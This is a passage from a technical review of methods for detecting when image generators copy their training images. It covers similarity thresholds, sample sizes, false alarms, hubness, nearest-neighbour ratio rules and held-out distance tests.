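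Ross and colleagues chose the cutoffs of 250 and 300 because images further down the lists no longer looked like copies. These cutoffs are sensible, but the labels cover only about 1% of the generated images and would miss any copies that both measures ranked low.

If two measures find different copies, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 40 copies and the other finds 30, with 10 in common. If the two lists are independent, the total is about 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. Together the measures found 60, so both missed about 60. Both measures probably tend to miss the same difficult copies, so the true total would be higher.

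SSCD's training on much larger pictures may be part of the problem, so an encoder trained on 32-pixel images might do better. Until someone shows that, the safest approach is to use two measures and inspect the top-ranked pairs from each. Labelling the roughly 1,100 pairs from both models would take about three hours at ten seconds a pair. It would take much longer for large, detailed pictures, or for medical scans that need an expert.

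### Too few generated images

A perfect comparison still misses a copy that the generator did not happen to produce. Let r be the share of a generator's images that are copies, and assume that each image is a copy or not independently of the others. One image is original with probability 1 − r, so n images are all original with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of seeing at least one copy is therefore

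1 − (1 − r)^n

| Share of images that are copies | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1% |

For a model that copies at rate r, researchers need to generate about 3/r images to have a 95% chance of seeing a copy. If they find no copies in 10,000 images, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that generates a million images a day would produce about 300 copies a day.

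The formula assumes that the test recognises every copy and that the search covers every original. If the test recognises only a share c of copies, and the search covers the originals of only a share f, then r × c × f replaces r. For example, if 1 generated image in 1,000 is a copy, a test that meets both assumptions needs about 3,000 generated images. If the test recognises 30% of copies and the search covers half of the originals, it needs about 20,000.

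Copies also come mostly from certain prompts, so the choice of prompts matters as well as the number of images. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 can cause copying, and that each of those prompts produces a copy in 5% of its images. If researchers generate 1,000 images, the chance of seeing a copy is 39% with one image from each of 1,000 random prompts, but 28% with 20 images from each of 50. Repeating a prompt makes more sense when researchers already suspect that it causes copying. Five images can reveal at most five originals behind a prompt, and Di and colleagues needed 20 images to find the prompt that led to 17 originals.

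Some searches look only for images that a model generates repeatedly, so they miss rarer copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* describes generating 500 images from each of 350,000 training captions, 175 million in all, and searching for groups of at least ten nearly identical images. This search found 109 copied images. It would detect only about 3% of captions that produce a copy 1% of the time, because 500 images would rarely include ten or more copies. Yarkoni and colleagues found copies that appeared fewer than ten times, including some that appeared only once.

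Their own search needed only 11,400 images because they chose prompts likely to cause copying. They also tried 35 short prompts written by real users that contained their product phrases, and 15 led to template copies. Choosing prompts this way takes much less computation than generating millions of images, but the results don't show how often copying happens in ordinary use. A better encoder or human review can't help when the sample contains no copy.

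### Originals outside the search

Somepalli and colleagues searched 0.6% of the training set and found matches for 1.88% of the generated images. The size of the search is not enough to estimate how many copies they missed, because the generator had seen the searched images in its final rounds of training and so probably copied them more often than the rest. Scaling up to the whole training set by dividing 1.88% by 0.6% would give more than 300%, which is impossible.

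The test can also miss copies if it searches only training images of the same category. Stein and colleagues looked for copies in 100,000 images from each of 41 generators. For ImageNet, they compared each generated image only with training images of the same class, which are about 1,300 images, or 0.1% of the training set. Fewer than 0.5% of the images from one large diffusion model were close to a training image in content without matching it pixel for pixel. That figure leaves out anything the model copied from another class.

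Copying across categories happens, at least in text-to-image models. Yarkoni and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of coffee mugs and then prompted it for tea cups. The backgrounds of the generated images resembled those of the mug pictures, either blending several together or repeating their colours and textures. A search restricted to pictures of tea cups would have missed the source.

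The obvious solution is to search the whole training set, which is easy for ImageNet. With embeddings of 1,024 numbers, comparing 100,000 generated images with all 1.28 million training images would take less than a minute on the graphics card assumed earlier. For web-scale training sets, most of the work is downloading and encoding the images. The makers of some models, such as Midjourney, have not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot search it all. Yarkoni and colleagues instead looked for originals on the web, which takes a person's time and cannot prove that the model was trained on the picture.

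### Pictures assembled from several originals

A generator can also combine pieces of several training images. With the simplified encoder described above, a picture made of quarters from four photographs would have a similarity of 0.25 to each of them. A picture with one copied quarter and three original ones would score the same, although the first is entirely copied. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their search to find such combinations and cannot rule them out.

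Yarkoni and colleagues found pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 that combined two and sometimes three originals. In one, a tattoo came from one photograph of a real person and the hair from another. They suspect that some pictures blend smaller fragments from many more originals, which would make the sources almost impossible to trace, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Their experiment with coffee mugs is stronger evidence, because they knew exactly which pictures they had used for the extra training. They first used three photographs of a mug in different places, with crude patterns pasted onto it. The model reproduced the photographs with new patterns and also blended them. The researchers then used three realistic product pictures, with the designs fitted to the mug as an online shop would do. The model no longer reproduced any of the pictures as a template, but it still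 blended them and repeated individual objects, which a search for copies of whole templates would have missed.

Generating more images or using a better whole-image encoder does not help here, because each blended picture still scores low against every original. Comparing patches can match the tattoo to one photograph and the hair to another, if the search covers the whole training set and not just a shortlist. But it will also match many ordinary fragments, such as plain walls and patches of sky, and researchers have no agreed rule for how many matching fragments count as a copy.

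A person can tell distinctive matches from ordinary ones. The user study included blended pictures, and Yarkoni and colleagues report that people could easily match the elements to their originals. But the volunteers had the originals in front of them. A reviewer who sees only the generated picture is unlikely to notice that the tattoo belongs to a real person.

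## When does the test flag images that copy nothing?

Loosening the threshold, comparing patches and searching more of the training set all help catch copies that the usual test misses, but they also cause more false alarms. Most false alarms come from pictures that really do look alike for reasons other than copying, so a better encoder removes only some of them.

### Plain pictures

Two unrelated photographs of a small bird against a clear sky are close in pixel distance, because nearly every pixel is the same blue. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, each bird covers 3% of its picture in a different place, and the birds differ from the sky by 0.5. Only 6% of the pixels differ, so the distance (the square root of the average squared difference) is √(0.06 × 0.5²), or about 0.12. A copy of a busy street scene that came out 0.15 brighter everywhere would be 0.15 from the original, which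 is further apart than the two bird photographs.

Kriplani and colleagues tested whether a corrected pixel distance, which takes other nearby training images into account, solves this problem. They generated 5,000 images with diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and examined the ten closest to the training set. Most were blurry, nearly a single colour, and had matched other plain pictures without reproducing anything specific to a training image. Counting those ten as copies would give a copying rate of 0.2%, but almost all of them would be false positives. Ten images are a small sample, but they are the ones a researcher would look at first.

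The *MONET* dataset paper reports the same trouble with a perceptual hash, a quick way of finding duplicates. The hash shrinks a picture to a 32×32 greyscale version, keeps only its broadest patterns of light and dark, and turns them into 64 bits. Two copies of a picture should differ in very few bits. But the pairs that differed in only one bit included unrelated striped patterns, a bee and a motocross rider on plain backgrounds, and a shoe and a memory card on white.

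SSCD handles such pictures better, which is why the dataset's makers used it as a second check, but Somepalli and colleagues still found false SSCD matches where the generated image had a simple texture. Plain pictures compress to very small files, so a reviewer can find them by sorting the flagged images by file size and looking at the smallest first.

### Charts, quotation cards and other shared formats

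*MONET* also shows two false alarms from SSCD itself. Two bar charts with the same visual design but different titles and data have a similarity of 0.92, and two quotation cards with the same portrait but different words have a similarity of 0.91. Both scores are far above 0.75, the threshold at which the dataset's makers treated images as duplicates and kept only one.

SSCD's similarity scores reportedly depend little on text inside an image. Its training probably encourages this, because it learns to match images with edited versions, some of which have text pasted over them. But words and numbers make up most of a chart's content.

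A generator that has learned what bar charts look like will therefore tend to produce images that score high against some training chart, even if it invents all the data. The same probably applies to slides, certificates, screenshots and forms. The dataset's makers suggest comparing the text in the two images as well, and a memorisation test could do this for any flagged pair that contains writing. Adding a second visual measure helps less reliably. The perceptual hash separated the two charts (20 of 64 bits differed) but not the quotation cards (4 bits differed).

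Checking a threshold by hand can easily miss false matches between images such as charts or cards. The dataset's makers inspected random pairs from each 0.05-wide band of similarity and found that those above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates. But if 1 pair in 200 were a false match of this kind, a random sample of 50 pairs would have a 78% chance of including none. The makers do not report how many of the 5.22 million images that SSCD removed were false matches.

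Similar captions can also make unrelated images alike. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) warns that this can cause false SSCD matches. In a test by Majhi and Bagchi, one of 2,365 control images scored above 0.5 against the training image paired with its caption.

### Collections in which everything looks alike

*ScoreDial* (2026), a paper on controlling visual attributes of generated images, shows how much it matters when a training set contains only one kind of picture. The researchers trained generators on small collections and used SSCD to compare 50 images from each generator with its training images. They also measured how close each training image was to its nearest neighbour in the same collection.

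| Subject | Training images | Generated images, average | Generated images, highest | Training images, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres | 984 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Food | 479 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Soap | 800 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Interiors | 100 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the test flags the average generated tyre as a copy, although it is much less similar to the training tyres than the training tyres are to each other. Part of that gap is artificial, because the researchers had added mirrored copies of some tyre pictures to the collection. The food and soap collections have no mirrored copies, and some generated images of food and soap also score above 0.5, but no generated interior does. The threshold is probably too high for interiors, since the test would miss a generated room that scored 0.45, even though that room would be far closer to a training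 image than is normal in that collection.

SSCD's training helps to explain the difference. It pushes apart the embeddings of different training images, so the network has not learned to separate one tyre or one embryo from another. Kriplani and colleagues therefore advise using SSCD only on collections that resemble its training data, such as ImageNet or general web images. The brain scans discussed earlier are an extreme example of images unlike that data.

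Better images can also be more similar to the training data without copying it, which is one possible explanation for the correlation between FID and distance in the Kaggle competition.

The usual response to false positives is to raise the threshold. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* uses 0.85 instead of 0.6. To choose the new value, the researchers shifted 100 real embryo images by up to 10 pixels in each direction, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, and searched the 85,716 training images for the closest match to each. The search returned the original for 99 of them. The researchers also compared generated images with their closest real counterparts.

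The first step shows that SSCD can recognise an embryo after small changes, and how high a slightly altered copy scores. It does not show how high an unrelated embryo scores, and the false-alarm rate depends on that. The second step gives some idea, but it used images from the same generators the researchers wanted to test. If a generator's images were all loose copies, a threshold set just above their scores would flag none of them.

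The researchers could have measured the false-alarm rate directly by running the same search on their test set, the 1,000 real images from a different year that they used to compute FID. This would have shown how often a picture of a new embryo scores above 0.85.

The final check of 50 images per generator and setting is too small to measure the false-alarm rate well, because a threshold that raises a false alarm for 2% of images would raise none in a set of 50 about 36% of the time.

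### Why a threshold stops working on a larger training set

The test keeps only the highest similarity, so every extra training image is another chance for an unrelated picture to pass the threshold. If an unrelated pair passes with probability p, and there are N training images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the pass rate p is one in a million, a generated image has about a 2% chance of a false match among the 20,579 dog photographs of the Kaggle competition. With a million training images, the chance is 63%. The last column of the table below gives the pass rate that would keep the chance at 2%.

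| Training images | Chance of a false match if p is one in a million | False alarms in 10,000 original images | p needed to keep the chance at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,579 | 2% | about 200 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 63% | about 6,300 | 1 in 50 million |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | nearly all | 1 in 600 million |
| 2 billion | almost certain | nearly all | 1 in 100 billion |

A threshold chosen on a small collection can therefore fail on a large one, even with the same encoder and kind of picture. To keep the false-alarm rate steady, researchers must raise the threshold as the training set grows, and each increase causes more misses. The threshold also has to suit the number of images searched, which may be only part of the training set. Somepalli and colleagues found that 1.88% of their generated images scored above 0.5 when they searched 12 million training images. If one in ten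 of those matches was false, and false matches were equally likely to come from any training image, searching all two billion at the same threshold would raise a false alarm for about 27% of generated images.

The 63% figure is an upper limit, because some generated images are more likely than others to match an unrelated training image. Suppose that 1% of the generated images are plain and match a random training image with probability 1 in 10,000, while the other 99% never match an unrelated one. The average match probability is still one in a million, but at most 1% of the images can be falsely flagged, however large the training set.

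Real collections are probably closer to this second case. SSCD's vectors contain 512 numbers, and two vectors of that length pointing in random directions have less than a one in 10^27 chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.5. Even two billion random vectors would therefore produce no false alarms. Unrelated images pass the threshold because they share features such as a layout or a plain background. A bigger training set causes more false alarms mainly because it contains more pictures of peacocks, bar charts and empty skies.

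The same effect distorts comparisons between training data and held-out data when the two sets differ in size. Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026), in *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, trained diffusion models on tables of brain measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus. They used 80% of the people for training and held out the other 20%. For each generated row of measurements, they divided the Euclidean distance to the nearest training row by the distance to the nearest held-out row. A ratio below 1 means the training row is closer, which could be a sign of copying.

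The test would flag a perfect generator that had copied nothing. If the generated images come from the same population as the real ones, each real image is equally likely to be the nearest to a given generated image. Four-fifths of the real images are in the training set, so for 80% of generated images the nearest training image would be closer than the nearest held-out image, and the ratio of the two distances would fall below 1. The difference in distance may be tiny. In a space with 20 independent dimensions, a set four times as dense has nearest neighbours only about 7% closer.

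Whitbread and colleagues therefore cut both sets to the same size, matching them by population group. The ratio then fell below 1 for 49.8% of the rows from one model and 50.0% from the other, as expected without copying. They used tables, not images, but the argument does not depend on the type of data or the distance measure.

Their solution discards about three-quarters of the training rows, so if the generator copied a row, there is only about a one in four chance that the original is still in the comparison. Drawing several different subsets would recover some of the missing originals. But if copies were rare, they would barely change the overall percentage, just as they would barely change an average distance.

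### Images that are everyone's neighbour

In some feature spaces, a few images are the nearest neighbours of many others. Researchers call these images hubs, and the effect hubness. A hub among the training images could be the closest match for dozens of generated images unrelated to it or to each other.

In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) measured hubness in four encoders, each on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a collection of faces and a collection of bedrooms. For every real image they listed its five nearest neighbours in the same collection, then counted how many lists each image appeared in. The average is always five. Without hubness, the most frequently listed 1% of images would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of images would appear in no list.

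| Encoder | How often the top 1% appear, relative to the average | Images that appear in no list |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an older classifier | 9.8 to 16.6 times | 20–31% |
| Inception | 5.7 to 12.9 times | 20–28% |
| DINOv2 | 4.4 to 6.5 times | 10–14% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 to 10.1 times | 20–26% |

Even in the mildest case, ImageNet under DINOv2, the 1% of images that appeared most often were in about 22 nearest-neighbour lists each, while one image in ten appeared in none. In another test, one generated bedroom image fell within the neighbourhoods of 64 real ones.

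*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) attributes hubness to high-dimensional geometry in general, whatever the distribution of the data. Salvy and colleagues give a counterexample. If points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, hubness disappears even in high dimensions. They follow earlier work in blaming uneven density. Neighbours tend to lie towards the denser regions, so images there collect more appearances. In an ordinary bell-shaped cloud of points, the dense region is the centre. Two random points in high dimensions lie at nearly a right angle as seen from the centre, so by Pythagoras

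|x − y|² ≈ |x|² + |y|²

A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest is therefore slightly closer to almost everything.

Cosine similarity removes this particular advantage, because scaling puts every vector at the same distance from the centre, but it helps only partly. On average across the study's collections and encoders, scaling reduced the relative frequency of the top 1% from 8.8 to 6.0, and the share of images that appear in no list from 20% to 12%.

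Some of the remaining hubness arises because the average of the embeddings is not zero. The average cosine similarity of one image b to all the images in a collection is the dot product of b with their average embedding, m. If the embeddings point in all directions equally, m is zero and every image has the same average similarity. If they lean to one side, as Inception's non-negative features must, m is a long vector. If its length is 0.6, an image that points the same way as m has an average similarity of 0.6 to the collection, while an image 60 degrees away has 0.3. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) cites work that found less hubness when the embeddings have length 1 and an average of zero.

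It is unclear how many false alarms hubness causes in a memorisation test. Every generated image has a nearest neighbour, and a hub raises a false alarm only if the similarity passes the threshold. Hubness is therefore probably a bigger problem when researchers average the scores, or compare distances to two sets of images, than when they use a strict threshold. Salvy and colleagues did not test SSCD. Its training spreads embeddings apart, so it should have weaker hubs than a classifier, at least on the kinds of picture it was trained on.

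Researchers can look for hubs by counting how often each training image is the nearest match. A high count can also mean that the generator keeps reproducing one photograph. Comparing the generated images with each other helps to distinguish the two cases, because near-copies of one photograph must resemble each other, while images that match a hub more weakly can look quite different from one another.

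Several methods correct for hubs by adjusting the distances. One simple method divides the distance between two images by √(μ₁μ₂), where each μ is an image's average distance to its own nearest neighbours. Hubs have close neighbours, so their μ is small and the division increases their distance from other images. Salvy and colleagues found that repeating a correction of this kind until all the averages are equal almost eliminated hubness. Extending it to generated images also brought a measure of realism closer to human judgement, raising the correlation from 0.67 to 0.82 with DINOv3 on ImageNet.

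In a memorisation test, however, this correction could hide copies. Generators most often copy training images that appear many times, and the duplicates make μ very small. The example below uses invented distances. For each generated image, μ is its average distance to the nearest training images.

| Pair | Distance | μ of training image | μ of generated image | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
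| Ordinary pair, no copying | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Match with a hub, no copying | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| Copy of a photograph with many duplicates | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The correction moves the hub behind the ordinary pair, as intended, but it also makes the copy look like the most distant pair. Anyone who uses the correction to find copies should first remove duplicates from the training images, keeping one of each.

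### When people disagree about what a copy is

People can disagree about whether some matches are copies or false alarms. If someone asks for the French flag, a good generator draws three vertical bands that match thousands of training images. The test correctly detects that the pictures are nearly identical, but improving the encoder or changing the threshold can't settle whether this counts as memorisation. The same is true of logos and famous paintings such as *The Scream*, and reproducing a logo or a recent painting may also be a legal problem.

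The formal definition in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* excludes most flagged images, because too many training images lie close to them. But the same rule excludes a generated copy of a press photograph that thousands of websites have published, which many people would call clear copying.

It is also debatable whether the quotation cards in *MONET* are a false match. The paper counts the pair as one because the words differ, and aims to keep such images so that a generator can learn to draw text. But a photographer who took the portrait on both cards would probably say that the second card copies it.

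Researchers also classify the same score differently. *Finding NeMo* (2024), which looks for the neurons responsible for copying, starts from 500 prompts known to cause it. The researchers generated ten images for each prompt and compared them with the training image. If the highest SSCD score was above 0.7, they called the prompt verbatim memorised, and otherwise template memorised. A prompt whose highest score is 0.6 therefore counts as memorised in that paper, but not under the rule in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, which also uses 0.7.

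Writing the rule down before anyone looks at the results avoids some of this. Scardace and colleagues wrote a rule for exact duplicates in brain scans that allows for differences that leave the anatomy unchanged, such as uniform blur. Ordinary pictures have no equivalent of anatomy, but researchers can still decide in advance how to treat flags, logos, famous works and repeated layouts.

It also helps to count the disputed matches separately. Suppose reviewers look at 100 flagged pairs and find 40 copies of particular photographs, 25 matches involving logos, flags or famous paintings, and 35 pairs that merely look alike. The share of correct flags is 40% or 65%, depending on whether the reviewers count the 25 disputed matches as correct. If a study reports only one figure, readers can't see that choice and might wrongly attribute a difference between two studies to their encoders.

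## Does it help to compare the distance with other images?

A distance that would be unusually small for a picture of a busy street is ordinary for a picture of an empty sky, so one fixed threshold does not suit both. Researchers can instead test whether the distance is unusually small for the image in question. For comparison, they have used both the rest of the training set and held-out images.

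### How far away are the other training images?

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* first searched a million generated CIFAR-10 images using a fixed threshold on pixel distance, scaled from 0 to 1. Even at a strict threshold of 0.05, nearly all the matches were blue skies and green landscapes. SSIM and CLIP embeddings did not reliably identify the copies either.

Two of their examples show why. One generated picture of a blue sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training pictures of skies were about as close. A copy was slightly further from its original, at 0.07, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. Any distance threshold high enough to detect the copy would also flag the sky picture.

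They solved this by dividing the distance by the average distance to nearby training images:

calibrated distance = ℓ(g, t) / (α × average of ℓ(g, y) over the n nearest training images y)

Here g is the generated image, t is its nearest training image and ℓ is the pixel distance. They used α = 0.5 and n = 50, and report that the results were not sensitive to either choice. The constant α only rescales the score. At α = 0.5, a score of 1 means that t is half as far from g as the 50 images are on average.

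If the 50 training images nearest to the sky picture are on average 0.07 away from it, its score is 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.07), or 1.7. If the 50 nearest to the copy are on average 0.2 away, its score is 0.07 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 0.7. The copy now has the lower score, and a threshold of 1 separates the two.

The paper is ambiguous about which image's neighbours to average. Its figure measures distances from the generated image, but its text describes the neighbours of the matched training image, which is the version Stein and colleagues use. The choice hardly matters for a close copy, because the generated image and its original lie at almost the same point. It can matter for a new image whose nearest match lies in a region dense with training images.

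Calibration does not remove every false alarm. Kriplani and colleagues found that plain pictures were still wrongly flagged as copies under a corrected pixel distance. A calibrated pixel distance also keeps the weaknesses of comparing pixels, so it can still miss a copy shifted by two pixels.

### The ratio of the two nearest distances

A simpler rule uses only the second-nearest training image. It flags a generated image if

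d₁ / d₂ < 1/3

where d₁ and d₂ are the Euclidean distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. The rule comes from Yoon, Choi and colleagues, in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, adopted it and describe the one-third as an empirical value that matches what people perceive as memorisation.

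Suppose a generated image is at a distance of 2 from its nearest training image and 9 from the next nearest. The ratio is 0.22, so the rule flags it. The sky picture has many neighbours at about the same distance, so its ratio is close to 1 and the rule does not flag it.

Unlike a fixed threshold, the rule does not raise more false alarms as the training set grows. If training images are spread evenly around a new picture, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside the sphere that reaches the second-nearest. A sphere with a third of the radius has (1/3)^D of the volume in D dimensions, so that is the chance that the nearest image falls inside it and causes a false alarm, however many training images there are. The chance is about one in 3.5 billion for images that vary in 20 independent ways, but one in 9 for images that vary in only 2.

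Comparing distances can wrongly suggest memorisation when a subject is rare, because real images are not spread evenly. If the training set contains only one photograph of a lighthouse, a new picture of a lighthouse may lie far closer to that photograph than to any other training image, especially under an encoder that groups pictures by subject.

Gu and colleagues applied the rule to 10,000 images from EDM, a diffusion model they had trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained the model on all 50,000 images, the rule flagged none at any point in training. When they trained it on 1,000 images with ten times the usual number of passes through the data, the rule flagged over 90%. They also gave each of the 50,000 images a random label and trained the model to generate images by label. The rule then flagged more than 65%, so it can detect copying on the full dataset.

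### How a duplicate hides a copy

If the training set also contains a slightly different version of the copied image, at a distance of 2.1 from the generated one, the ratio rises from 0.22 to 2/2.1, or 0.95, and the rule no longer flags the copy. This is a serious weakness, because generators most often copy images that are repeated in the training set.

Duplicates may partly explain why Gu and colleagues found no copies with the full dataset. In the extraction study, about a million images contained copies of 1,280 different CIFAR-10 pictures. At that rate, 10,000 images would contain at least 12 copies. But the two studies used different models, and each model in the extraction study was trained on only half of the dataset, so duplicates are not the only possible reason.

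Averaging over 50 neighbours is less affected by a single duplicate. For the copy at 0.07, one duplicate at the same distance raises the calibrated score only from 0.71 to 0.72. However, the training images that Somepalli and colleagues found to closely match Stable Diffusion's outputs appeared 34 times on average. If 34 of the 50 neighbours are versions of the same picture, the score rises to about 1.25, and a threshold of 1 would miss the copy.

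The obvious repair is to remove duplicates from the training set before searching. Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, did this for an ImageNet generator. They compared images in the compressed form that the generator itself works on, and removed training images that lay within a distance of 35 of another. They then flagged a generated image if

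1.82 × d₁ < d₂

This is looser than the one-third rule, because the nearest image can be up to 55% as far away as the second-nearest and still be flagged. Writing the rule as a multiplication avoids dividing by zero when both distances are 0. The rule flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images at every setting they tried, but they add that this does not guarantee the model memorised nothing.

A low figure under a looser rule is better evidence against near-exact copying than the same figure under the one-third rule, but it is much less informative about template copies. A shop's pictures of one room with different carpets may lie too far apart for the clean-up to remove them, yet a generated version of the room will be about equally close to several of them. The ratio then stays near 1 because the second-nearest image is another picture of that room. Raising the clean-up threshold would merge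 more of these sets, but it would also merge unrelated pictures that look alike.

### A third becomes a ninth

The one-third rule applies to Euclidean distance, and someone who uses cosine distance has to convert it. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so

d₁ / d₂ < 1/3 is equivalent to c₁ / c₂ < 1/9

where c₁ and c₂ are the two cosine distances. Suppose the nearest training image has a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the next has 0.70. The cosine distances are 0.05 and 0.30, and their ratio is one sixth. That is below a third but above a ninth. The Euclidean distances are 0.32 and 0.77, with a ratio of 0.41, so the original rule does not flag this image. Using one third on cosine distances would flag it, and would let the nearest image be 58% as far away as the second-nearest in Euclidean terms.

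The conversion matters because researchers use both measures. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the two nearest training images for each of 4,000 generated samples, using either cosine similarity or a normalised Euclidean distance. Researchers must square a ratio from one measure, or take its square root, before comparing it with a ratio from the other.

*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) keeps the Euclidean version and the one-third threshold. It applies the rule to finished images and to intermediate images from a process that denoises in repeated cycles. It notes that a rising share of flagged images does not show how many different training images the model has copied.

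Others have changed which image counts as the second-nearest. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes models trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and deer. The second-nearest neighbour of a generated car was sometimes a deer, which made the average distance fluctuate and the model seem to memorise cars earlier than it had. The researchers therefore accepted only a second neighbour of the same class.

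### How far away are held-out images?

Held-out images give a more direct idea of what is normal, because any closeness between them and the training set is ordinary resemblance. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built a test on this idea:

1. For each generated image, find the distance to its nearest training image. Do the same for each held-out image.
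2. Put all the distances in one list and rank them from smallest to largest.
3. From the ranks, count the pairs of one generated and one held-out image in which the generated image is the further from the training set. Call this number U.

With a perfect generator, the generated image would be further from the training data than the held-out image in about half of the pairs. If three generated images have distances of 2, 3 and 6, and three held-out images have distances of 5, 7 and 8, the generated image is further in only one of the nine pairs (6 against 5). U is therefore 1, compared with about 4.5 for a perfect generator.

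With more images, the test expresses the gap from one half in standard deviations. For m generated and n held-out images,

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A Z well below zero means copying, because the generated images lie closer to the training set than new real images do, and a Z well above zero means underfitting, because they lie further away. If the generator were perfect, Z would fall below −5 about once in 3.5 million tests.

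The size of Z depends on the number of images tested, so it does not measure how much a generator copies. If the generated image is further from the training data than the real one in 45% of pairs, Z is −3.9 with 1,000 images of each kind and −12.2 with 10,000 of each, for the same generator. Rare copying also has little effect on Z. If 100 of 10,000 generated images are exact copies and the rest behave like new real images, the generated image is further away in 49.5% of pairs and Z is −1.2, which could easily be chance.

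A generator can also copy in some parts of the feature space and underfit in others. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells by clustering the training images, and compute Z in each cell. On handwritten digits, a variational autoencoder scored −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another. Their summary score, C_T, averages Z across the cells, giving more weight to those with more held-out images and leaving out those in which the generator produces very little. Bai and colleagues used C_T to test Memorization Rejection.

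Generated and held-out images are both compared with the same training set, so hubs and lookalike subjects affect both sets of distances equally. The two sets of images can also differ in size. Whitbread and colleagues had to cut their training set to the size of their held-out set because they measured distances to both.

For each training image, *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) divides the distance to the nearest held-out image by the distance to the nearest generated image. An average far from 1 can reveal widespread copying. But the paper argues that the ratio is a poor guide to whether the model memorised an individual image, because it measures only how close the generated images come, not how much the model depends on having seen the training image.

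### A blatant copier that passes

*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a simple generator that passes the 2020 test. The data are points on a plane that form two interlocking half-moons. The generator returns a training point 40% of the time, and the other 60% of its output is a noisy, badly fitted version of the half-moons.

The copies always lie closer to the training set than held-out points do, which pulls the score towards copying, but the noisy points usually lie further away and pull it back. If 60% of the generated points are noisy, and a noisy point is further away than a held-out one in five pairs out of six, then the generated point is further away in 0.6 × 5/6, or exactly half, of all pairs, and the generator looks perfect. Dividing the plane into cells doesn't help where copies and noise fall in the same cell.

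Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose to judge copying one training point at a time. In their definition, a generated image is a copy of a training image if it falls in some ball centred on that training image for which both of these hold:

- the generator puts at least λ times as much of its output into the ball as the real population does
- the real population puts no more than a share γ into the ball

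Generated images in a small ball around a training image count as copies if the ball holds at most a share γ of real photographs and its share of generated images is at least λ times as large. Suppose researchers set λ to 20 and γ to one in 10,000. If one real photograph in 100,000 falls in the ball but one generated image in 1,000 does, the generator over-produces that region a hundredfold, so its images there count as copies. The copy rate is the share of all generated images that copy any training image. It is 40% for the half-moon generator and 0 for one that matches the real distribution exactly.

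Estimating the rate is difficult because the balls around copied images are tiny and may contain no real image except the one in the centre. The method therefore measures the share of real images in a larger ball and scales it down, assuming that the share shrinks as a power of the radius. Halving the radius divides the share by 1,024 in ten dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve, so an error of two dimensions changes the answer fourfold. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the method works with enough data if the population is smooth in this way, and that no method can give a guarantee without some such condition.

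They also describe copying that their definition misses. If a generator puts a colour filter over its training images, the results are far from the originals in pixel space, although anyone could see the copying. The definition can also raise false alarms. If a generator invents one picture and repeats it constantly, the ball around the nearest training image may contain many generated images even though real images very rarely fall there, so the invention counts as a copy.

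### Authenticity

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, combine the two ideas of judging each sample separately and reporting a single rate. They imagine a generator that flips a biased coin. With probability A it invents a sample, and otherwise it takes a training example and adds a little noise:

output distribution = A × (invented samples) + (1 − A) × (noisy copies)

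The authenticity score estimates A. A generated image counts as unauthentic if it is at least as close to its nearest training image as that training image is to any other training image. For example, a generated image is unauthentic if its distance to its nearest training image is 3 and the distance from that training image to the nearest other training image is 5.

The authenticity score was tested on entries to a 2020 competition for generating synthetic intensive-care records. The judges had ranked 16 entries by how well predictive models trained on the synthetic records performed. The winner had only added random noise to the real records, and the score correctly placed it among the least authentic entries.

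A near-exact copy almost always lies closer to its original than any other training example does, so a sample that fails this condition is probably not a near-exact copy. But meeting the condition doesn't show that a sample is a copy, because original samples often meet it too. If the generator is perfect, its samples and the training examples are interchangeable, and a sample that meets the condition, and so is scored as unauthentic, is just one of two points that are each other's nearest neighbours. About 62% of points scattered uniformly at random over a plane belong to such a pair, and the share falls towards a half in many dimensions.

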